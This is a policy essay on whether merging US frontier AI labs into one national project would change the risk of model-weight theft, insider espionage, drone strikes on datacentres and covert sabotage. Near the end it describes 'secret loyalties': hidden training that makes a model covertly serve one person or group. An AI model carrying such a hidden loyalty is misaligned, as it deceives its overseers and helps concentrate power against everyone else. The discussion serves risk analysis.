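Hadshar and Davidson think that one merged project would be harder to steal from if nothing else changed. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money for security than any of the companies it replaced, and its closeness to the government would give it access to the best official protection.

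They think, however, that foreign governments might attack a single national project sooner, and with people and methods those governments would otherwise hold back. If announcing the merger immediately makes the project a foreign state's top priority, but the project needs two years to reach SL5, it will face the heaviest attacks with roughly the defences its companies had before.

The merged project could also have a larger attack surface. Merging reduces the number of separate security systems, but other parts of the attack surface grow with staff and buildings. Hadshar gave the example of three laboratories with 100 employees each, which the government merges and expands to 1,000 people to beat China. If one person in 1,000 is a spy, the chance of having at least one is 26 per cent among 300 people and 63 per cent among 1,000. Vetting that kept out four spies in five would more than make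 up for this, cutting the larger project's chance to 18 per cent. But a project that is tripling its staff in a hurry may not vet them that well.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is unclear whether merging would make theft of the weights less likely overall. They think merging would do more to keep out criminals and weaker states, which might give up, than to keep out China, which has more skill and a stronger reason to persist. On this view, merging is better at stopping dangerous models from spreading than at protecting the American lead.

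They lean against merging, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in one project. Theft matters less to their view, but they say they could be wrong if only a merged project can be secure enough.

### What critics said about the argument

A merged project with more chips would probably have a better model at any given date, and thieves would be more tempted to steal it. One critic thought it unfair to compare projects at the same date, because the danger depends on what a model can do. The critic argued that thieves have the same incentive to steal an equally capable model whoever owns it, and that the merged project guards it better. If merging also speeds up progress, that effect should be assessed separately.

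Hadshar accepted that her reasoning was probably confused in places, but she still argued that a merger would suggest to China that the US government considered AGI decisive and wanted to dominate. China might then try harder to steal a model that was no better than a private company's. The critic found this plausible but didn't think "incentive" was the right word, since the model would be worth no more than before. Hadshar changed the word in the essay to "motivation".

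The critic is right that equal capability is the fairer comparison, but the signal a merger would send to China could still matter. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb. Separate companies at SL5 would fall silent too, so a merger would add to a signal that China might already have received.

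The merger's purpose may also matter. China might be less alarmed by a US project set up to make AI safe than by one set up to win a race. Hadshar thought winning a race was much more likely to be the purpose.

Another critic doubted that early attacks would do much harm, because a model that can't yet automate research or cause a disaster is less useful to a thief. Hadshar agreed that the thief would get a weaker model, but worried that strong security might still not be ready when the models became dangerous.

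The same critic expected a merged project to have a smaller attack surface if its total resources stayed the same. For example, its security team would have to check one set of software libraries instead of three slightly different ones. That seems right for a simple merger, but Hadshar's example also includes 700 new employees, so the two were partly answering different questions.

The most serious objection to keeping projects separate is that a thief can target the least secure one. With several companies, there are also more people who might leak the same secret. Hadshar replied that separate projects don't have to be as secure as a merged one, as long as each is secure enough for the risks involved. She also doubted that a merged project would employ fewer people.

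Competition helps speed more than it helps security. When several companies race, the best-managed one sets the pace, and one critic argued that a single project would probably be managed less well than that one. But a thief looks for the company with the weakest security, so a common standard is most useful if it improves that company. If three companies each have a 10 per cent chance of a theft and a fourth has a 40 per cent chance, the chance of at least one theft is 56 per cent. Bringing the fourth company down to 10 per cent reduces that to 34 per cent.

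### Counting the thefts

Suppose four companies have equally good models, and each has a 20 per cent chance of a theft over the next few years. If the risks are independent, the chance that all four escape is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is 59 per cent. If a foreign state needs only one of the models, a merged project is safer as long as its own risk is below 59 per cent, which is almost three times the risk at each company.

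In general, if *n* companies each have a risk *p*, merging reduces the chance of any theft when the merged project's risk is below

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This limit falls if the risks are linked. Four companies that use the same chips could all lose their models through one flaw. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes all four, and each company has enough separate risk to bring its total to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one theft is 44 per cent. If all the risk comes from shared flaws, the chance is only 20 per cent, because any flaw that exposes one company exposes all four.

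The comparison also depends on whether the companies hold the same secrets. If each has a different quarter of everything worth stealing, one theft reveals only a quarter. The table shows how low a merged project's risk of theft would have to be for it to lose less on average than the four companies, assuming a thief gets everything the victim has.

| How the companies' risks are linked | Same secrets | Half in common, half different | All different |
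|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 59% | 40% | 20% |
| 10% chance of a flaw that exposes all four | 44% | 32% | 20% |
| Every theft comes from a shared flaw | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The left-hand column is probably closest for weights, because a thief who has one frontier model gains much less from a second of similar ability. The middle column seems more realistic for algorithmic insights, because the companies' methods vary more. Employees carry many of these methods from one company to another, but a thief could still learn something new from each company.

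A recent criminal case shows how much more a single leak could reveal after a merger. In October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The complaint alleges that people used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with the government. If the charge is true, the device could have picked up OpenAI's secrets but few of Google's or Anthropic's, while one in the leadership's conference room at a merged project might have picked up secrets from all three.

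Compartments would limit this kind of loss. If a typical thief got only half of the merged project's secrets, every figure in the table would double, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. The project's leaders would still need to know something about most compartments, so a device in their conference room could reveal more than a device in a researcher's office.

The table also leaves out the heavier attacks that a merged project could face. Suppose a foreign state has four teams, each with a 20 per cent chance of stealing from a different company. If the companies merge, all four teams can attack the merged project. If its defences are no better than before and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one team succeeds is still 59 per cent, but a single success now gets the state everything.

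Merging therefore has to make each attempt harder. If it halves each team's chance of success to 10 per cent, the risk of a theft falls to 34 per cent. According to the top row of the table, that is better than four separate companies if they have at least half of their secrets in common, but worse if their secrets are all different. The true risk might be lower than 34 per cent, because catching one team would alert the guards to the others.

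Merging companies would reduce the risk of theft by less if they were already very secure. If four companies each have a 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one theft is 19 per cent. For the two to five projects in Hadshar's estimate, the chance ranges from about 10 to 23 per cent. A merged project with a 5 per cent risk would still have a lower chance of theft, but reaching 5 per cent would be harder if it attracted all the attackers.

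### Plans for a national project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (reported in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). It specifically asked for long-term contracts with leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and for priority in obtaining supplies. These measures would not require the companies to merge, and they don't address vetting or theft.

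Comparing an AI programme to the Manhattan Project does not necessarily mean that it is centralised. Officials have likened the urgency and ambition of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, to those of the Manhattan Project. But in July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 separate projects involving 342 institutions, Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) reports. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

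Harris and Harris give much more detail about security. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, datacentre executives and researchers at AI companies. They expect a national project to need a public-private partnership, which the Department of Energy would probably oversee. They don't settle whether the government should nationalise the companies, give them contracts or only offer incentives. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that the government could run a national project well from day to day.

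Under the plan, the government would pay for security, control of the AI systems and oversight, and private investors would fund most of the rest in return for a share of the profits. The project would need new datacentres in remote places. Several teams had looked into upgrading an existing datacentre to the necessary level of security and tentatively concluded that it could not be done. If they are right, merging today's companies would not by itself give the project secure datacentres.

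Harris and Harris would also change how the project hires. Everyone would need vetting, including detailed questions about family and travel, and would have to accept continuous monitoring and hand over personal phones and laptops for review. Harris and Harris consider ordinary clearances too slow and want private firms to do better checks, which the government would then recognise. An executive order could let companies hire and dismiss people based on those checks.

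They would not exclude foreigners altogether. A senior researcher told them that well over half the researchers at frontier laboratories were foreign-born, so they suggest a large expansion of Limited Access Authorization, the clearance system's narrow exception for non-citizens. They expect remote sites and surveillance to put some researchers off, but think many of the best would come anyway, because those researchers see the work as a calling and wouldn't want to be left behind.

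Harris and Harris also claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Readers can't check this, because Harris and Harris keep many of their sources anonymous and have blacked out parts of the text. If it is true, a quick merger would be risky. Four companies with one spy each would become one project with four spies, any of whom might move to a more important compartment. The project would have to vet everyone again before letting the companies' staff share secrets, and its research would suffer in the meantime.

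Many of their recommendations don't require a merger. They want the government to send regular threat reports to the frontier laboratories and the NSA to work directly with all of them. These measures could begin while the companies were still competing, and would be useful whether or not a national project followed.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers how the government might use the Defense Production Act to force the companies together. The Act may allow it to control the supply of computing power and compel companies to accept contracts. If the government reserved enough chips for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the companies would formally remain private. She notes that experts dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

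She takes no position on whether the government should do this. Most of her suggested safeguards concern unsafe AI systems, but two would also help after a theft: written plans for responding to stolen weights, and an emergency channel to the project's leaders modelled on CRITIC, the government's system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC reduced the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. If an AI project learned of a theft that quickly, it might be able to cut a connection before all the weights had left.

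Some safeguards against concentrated power would make theft easier. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project could do only pretraining and safety testing, then share models close to the frontier with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. If the companies received the weights, each company would be another place to steal them from. The project could keep the weights and let the companies work through an interface, but the companies would then depend on the project for everything they sold.

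### Since October 2026

No plan to merge the American laboratories appears to have advanced since the start of October 2026. The government has mainly worked on supervising separate companies. On 4 October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's new official term for AI (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

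The force is a group of officials and outside advisers, not a research project. It has 120 days to report to the president, which puts the deadline around the start of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a charter that covers risks to banking, energy, water and other services, as well as standards for advanced models. It also cites media reports that the force will consider whether laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches and hacking to the government.

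Clayton has described the government's role as a "cop on the beat". In an interview on 17 October, reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said that incident reporting and response were a central priority, and that he wanted to build on the companies' voluntary commitments without holding back their work. The task force set up committees at its first meeting on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable. Clayton told CNBC afterwards that AI companies and the government had to guard against commercial and state espionage.

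Commentators still disagree about government control of AI. Ackerman calls for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) because he thinks oligarchs shouldn't control something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction. The R Street Institute opposes government control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A duty to report breaches could give separate companies one advantage of a merged project. If a thief got into one company through a flaw in software that the others also use, they could fix the flaw before the thief tried them. A company that discovers a break-in now may prefer to keep quiet, because a public admission could frighten customers and investors. A confidential report to the government would be easier to make, but officials would have to pass on the technical details quickly and leave out the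 victim's name.

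## Does concentration make a better target for attack?

A foreign state that wants to steal America's best AI model has to break into only one of the companies that have it, but to stop America from having such a model it must sabotage all of them. In the earlier example of four companies, each with an independent 20 per cent risk, the chance of at least one theft was 59 per cent. If each company has the same independent risk of being stopped by sabotage, the chance that all four are stopped is 0.16 per cent. If the companies merge and both risks stay at 20 per cent, theft becomes about a third as likely, and sabotage that stops all the work becomes 125 times as likely.

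When one company leads and the second is three months behind, an attack on the leader alone sets the country back only about three months, because the second company carries on. A country with a single project loses as much time as the repairs take.

An attacker might destroy the computers, quietly damage the work, kill or threaten the people who understand it, or seize the whole site. RAND's list of attack routes, which Nevo reproduces, includes armed break-ins and military takeovers as well as hacking and bribery.

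### What another copy costs

Keeping copies at other sites helps protect a project's work from destruction, but each copy gives thieves another place to try. Suppose that over a few years each site has a 5 per cent chance of a theft and a 10 per cent chance of destruction, and that the risks are independent. With *n* full copies, each at its own site, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95ⁿ and the chance of losing every copy is 0.1ⁿ.

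| Full copies | Chance of at least one theft | Chance of losing every copy | The last copy is worth having if a total loss is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | – |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | half as bad as a theft |
| 3 | 14% | 0.1% | 5 times as bad |
| 4 | 19% | 0.01% | 48 times as bad |

The second copy cuts the risk of loss by nine percentage points and raises the risk of theft by just under five. The third raises the risk of theft by nearly as much but cuts the risk of loss by only 0.9 points, because little of that risk is left. A company would probably consider a total loss worse than a theft, since it might not survive losing the model. For everyone else, the theft of a model that can help build weapons may be worse than its loss.

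An enemy at war would not attack sites independently. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a war in which the enemy destroys every site, and separate risks bring each site's total chance of loss to 10 per cent. The chance of losing all three copies is then 5 per cent, 50 times the figure in the table. If the chance of such a war is only 1 per cent and each site's total risk is still 10 per cent, the chance of losing all three is about 1.1 per cent.

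Thefts at different sites can be linked too. If the sites are identical and one flaw gives access to all of them, extra copies add little theft risk, but a saboteur might use the same flaw to disable every site.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids part of this conflict. A company can encrypt a backup of the weights and split the key into three pieces, so that any two restore it and one alone reveals nothing. If each piece has the same risks as a site in the example, there is a 0.7 per cent chance that a thief gets at least two pieces and a 2.8 per cent chance that the company loses at least two. One working site plus this backup has a 5.7 per cent chance of a theft and a 0.3 per cent chance of losing the weights for good. Both risks are lower than with a second full copy, provided the encrypted file survives, and the company can store that file in many places.

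A backup also helps if armed intruders get into the building. The guards can make the weights there unreadable by erasing the keys on the chips, but they might hesitate too long if this would destroy the project's only copy of the model.

### Large, fixed and slow to replace

Backing up a model's weights doesn't protect the computers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin argues that datacentres are hard to defend because they are large and can't move, and hard to replace because they take a lot of money and labour to build. The average datacentre has historically covered about 100,000 square feet. Abilene Building 10, the Texas building used in the earlier cost estimate, covers more than seven times that.

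The largest American AI data centres, including the Abilene campus used by OpenAI and xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, have, or are planned to have, around a gigawatt of power each, about half the capacity of the Hoover Dam. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* estimates that such sites cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, mostly because of the chips. A long-range attack drone can cost less than $100,000.

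Nobody can hide a site of this size for long, because satellites can see it and its power lines. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site under construction in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as a partner. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the video included a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", and two people familiar with the project confirmed the location.

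Mint's *Decoded* points out that damage to the power or cooling equipment can disable a site even if every server survives, and spare parts may be expensive or hard to find. Buyers of large transformers have recently waited two years or more. Harris and Harris add that many key datacentre components come from China, which could tamper with them before delivery, and that factories in Taiwan make most of the AI chips. So a project that spread its computers over ten sites could still depend on the same few suppliers for repairs.

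### The attacks of 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacentres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third datacentre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS confirmed all three incidents. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies datacentre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

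AWS had designed its services to survive the loss of a building. It groups its datacentres into regions, each with at least three zones. The zones have their own power and are spaced apart but within 100 kilometres of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). They are far enough apart to escape the same fire or flood, but one country's drones can easily reach all of them. The March attack knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. AWS had installed fences and guards to stop intruders, and they were no help against drones.

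A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. AWS announced in September that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", AWS wrote in an update quoted in Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Most customers kept their data because the attacks came one at a time, which gave them weeks between the two failures to move, as AWS had advised.

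Iranian state media also claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" the Bahrain site (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*). AWS reported damage in several zones, which is consistent with a further strike but doesn't confirm the one claimed.

In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three datacentres of the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian datacentres. This case is closer to an attack on an AI project because the sites held Yandex's three supercomputers, which use Nvidia A100 chips that Russia will struggle to replace under export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* describes a second strike in two days on a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga, about a sixteenth the size of a one-gigawatt AI site.

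All these attacks happened in wars that had other causes, and none was meant to stop a frontier AI project. They are good evidence that datacentres are vulnerable, but not that a rival would start a conflict to hit one. American sites are also much further from likely enemies than Bahrain is from Iran, though distance gives less protection than it used to. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on trucks and hit bombers at airfields thousands of kilometres from the front.

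### Sabotage behind an air gap

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz was much better protected than a commercial datacentre. Its main halls were underground, and the computers that controlled its centrifuges were not connected to the internet. Malware now known as Stuxnet got in anyway, probably on a portable device. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010.

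The plant was vulnerable partly because thousands of similar machines ran on the same control system, so one piece of software could damage many of them. A merged AI project that standardised its chips and code to save money would have the same weakness. At present, Google trains its models largely on chips it designs itself, while many of its rivals rely on Nvidia's, so an attack written for one kind of chip would not stop every project.

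Quiet sabotage might be even harder to notice in AI research than at Natanz, because training runs often give poor results for ordinary reasons, while a broken centrifuge is obvious. If a saboteur wastes a fifth of the computing in a 90-day run, the project loses 18 days and may spend many more looking for the fault in its own methods. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could tamper with both the software and the training data, and that doing both could cause more damage than either alone.

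Harris and Harris heard a similar scenario from national security professionals. China would wait until an American laboratory came close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at everything), steal what it needed, and then sabotage the laboratory in a way it could deny while Chinese companies finished the work. A merged project would be an attractive target for such an operation because it would hold the most complete secrets and be the only competitor worth stopping.

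Attackers kept returning to Natanz. An explosion cut off the plant's power in April 2021, and Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025. The United States also bombed Fordow, a second enrichment plant that Iran had built inside a mountain. Between Stuxnet and the bombing, however, Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and installed better ones. Sabotage delayed the programme but did not end it, and experts still disagree about how long the delay was.

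### A few people who can't be replaced

Attackers also targeted people in Iran's programme. Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four scientists linked to it, including one who worked at Natanz. In November 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the former head of Iran's nuclear weapons work. Iran blamed Israel for these deaths. In June 2025 Israel openly killed more than ten nuclear scientists in air strikes, several of them at home.

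The earlier killings did not stop the programme. In April 2021, five months after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, the highest level it had reached. By then enough people knew how to enrich uranium that no single death could remove the knowledge. An AI project with only 20 researchers in sealed compartments would be more fragile than Iran's programme.

Suppose each of 20 compartments has one expert, and each expert has a 5 per cent chance of dying, resigning or falling seriously ill in a given year. The chance that at least one compartment loses its only expert is 64 per cent. If each expert has an equally good deputy, the chance that some compartment loses both falls to about 5 per cent, but the deputies double the number of people who hold the experts' knowledge.

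The Iranian scientists were easy to reach because they lived in ordinary homes. Housing researchers on a guarded site, which RAND lists as a possible measure at its highest security level for insights, would protect them from assassins but put them all within reach of one missile. Nevo suggests that people who could undermine a system's security on their own may eventually need special protection. Bodyguards would provide this without moving everyone to the site.

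A foreign state would run a huge risk by killing researchers in the United States. It could instead hire them, blackmail them or publish something that ends their careers.

A hostile insider could also do more harm after a merger. An engineer who can change one company's training code can damage that company's models, but in a merged project she might damage the country's only frontier model. Requiring two people to approve each change would help a good deal. If one employee in 1,000 is a saboteur, the chance that two chosen at random are both saboteurs is about one in a million. The rule fails if the second person approves changes without understanding them, or if someone senior orders both to approve.

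That last possibility is the most serious for a merged project. In their essay for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson worry about "secret loyalties", hidden training that makes a model serve one person or group against everyone else's interests. They think these would probably be easier to install unnoticed in a single project, because fewer independent experts could expose them. A leader could then take control of the project without soldiers or a break-in, and no rival American project would have comparable models to resist with.

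### Would rivals attack to stop a bid for dominance?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that rival states would sabotage any country's bid to dominate through AI. The country might be able to disarm or coerce everyone else if it succeeded, and if it lost control of its AI, the resulting disaster might spread beyond its borders. Its rivals would consider both outcomes intolerable and would rather act early than wait.

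Rival states could begin by spying and covertly corrupting training runs, then attack power plants and cooling systems, and finally bomb the datacentres. In the resulting standoff, each state holds back because it expects the others to wreck its project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it describes the present situation reasonably well and want governments to make the standoff more stable, for example by building datacentres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

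One objection to a Manhattan Project for superintelligence is that its backers assume China would watch a large, visible project aimed at dominance and do nothing. Harris and Harris's plan gives China another reason to worry, because they want a national project to help disrupt similar projects in hostile countries from the start. A state that expects a rival's finished project to sabotage its own has a motive to attack before the rival finishes.

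There are good reasons to doubt that the threat of sabotage would work so well. Suppose the rival is 12 months behind and each successful attack delays the leader by six months. The rival needs two successes to draw level, and the second has to get past defenders who now expect it. If each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of success, the chance of two successes in a row is 16 per cent. An attack also does little once training is over, because the leader can store backups of the weights in many places and run them on any suitable chips it has left.

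The attacker's own datacentres are just as large and immobile, which exposes them to retaliation. Ukraine struck Yandex after Russia had struck Ukrainian datacentres, and next targeted a site under construction for Russia's largest bank. Between two nuclear powers, such an exchange could become far more dangerous than the AI project that started it. That risk could deter the first attack, or at least persuade the attacker to limit itself to deniable sabotage.

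Deniable sabotage is a different problem, because the victim can't easily tell it from an accident. If a project has 20 serious unexplained failures in a year and sabotage caused one of them, a government that retaliated after each failure would be wrong 19 times, while one that never retaliated would leave the saboteur free to continue. A secret attack also can't serve as a warning, because a victim that blames a bug for its failed training run doesn't learn that it should slow down. A third country might also stage an attack to make the United States blame China.

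The argument also depends on rivals knowing roughly how advanced the project is, and extreme security makes that harder. If the Chinese government could no longer find out what an American laboratory was doing, it might wrongly conclude that superintelligence was months away and attack a project that was years from it. Spies who steal methods can also report that the project poses no urgent threat. Agreed inspections would be safer than relying on spies, but they would give another group of people access to the site.

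A merged project would probably make such attacks somewhat more likely, because one successful attack would stop all the work and the merger could look like a bid for dominance. Hadshar and Davidson mention that it might provoke China to slow America down by other means, such as a blockade of Taiwan. A blockade would also cut off new chips for American companies that had stayed separate. But an attack on a government laboratory would more obviously be an attack on the United States, and fear of the response might protect a national project better than it protects a commercial datacentre in the Gulf.

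### Spreading out, digging in and keeping spares

The UAE had planned a single ten-square-mile campus with five gigawatts of power, starting with Stargate UAE. Four unnamed sources told Reuters that it will now probably build a network of datacentres across the country instead. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

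Spreading computers around the UAE would make it harder to destroy them all, but every site would still be within range of Iran. According to The Wall Street Journal, Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the country during the war. If the UAE split the five gigawatts across 25 sites, an attack of that size would amount to more than 100 drones and missiles per site. Air defences would stop many of them, but would have to cover all 25 sites.

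Chris Stokel-Walker reported in Scientific American that a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv datacentre of the Ukrainian web-hosting company MiroHost on 23 September 2026, but affected only about one customer in 20, because the company had reserved computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. An SL5 project could not copy this cheaply, because it can't rent ordinary computers abroad for its protected model. Each reserve site would need its own shielding, guards and special chips.

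Dispersal also conflicts with training, which may have to take place in one facility. Suppose a project divides one gigawatt of chips equally among three sites, each with an independent 10 per cent risk of destruction. It loses a tenth of its chips on average, the same as with a single site. Its chance of losing all of them falls from 10 to 0.1 per cent, but its chance of losing at least some rises to 27 per cent, and its largest training run may be only a third as big. Three full-size sites would avoid the limit on training, but would cost at least $150 billion instead of $50 billion.

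This suggests concentrating the chips for large training runs and dispersing everything else. The project could run finished models at several smaller sites, so research could continue after an attack. The largest training site would remain the obvious target, so most of the money for physical defence should probably go there.

NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists the defences under consideration in the UAE, including interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and additional power and cooling. Officials are also considering underground or mountain sites for the most sensitive data. Building underground would add to an already enormous cost, and part of the site would still be exposed to attack. Almost all the electricity a datacentre uses turns into heat, and a gigawatt of heat has to leave through pipes, fans or cooling towers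 on the surface.

Operators can take cheaper measures. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute suggested to Stokel-Walker that they build screens around generators and ventilation equipment, and hang nets to make a site harder to observe from the air. Radar and cameras can detect approaching drones, but a private company generally may not jam them or shoot them down without official permission, and some new drones have no radio link to jam. A company needs the government's help against drones even more than with vetting.

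Spare parts may be the best value. Nevo proposes a strategic reserve of critical AI components, modelled on America's petroleum reserve. If a destroyed transformer takes two years to replace and a stored one takes two months to install, a $10 million spare could save a $50 billion site 22 months of downtime. The reserve would also help during a blockade of Taiwan, although stored chips become outdated much faster than transformers or oil.

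Spreading a project across several sites does not protect it from a corrupt leader or from a flaw copied to every site. Separate companies offer some protection against both, because they have different leaders, different code and often different chips. Two half-sized projects with one site each would therefore be harder to stop than one project with two sites. But thieves would have two organisations to target instead of one.
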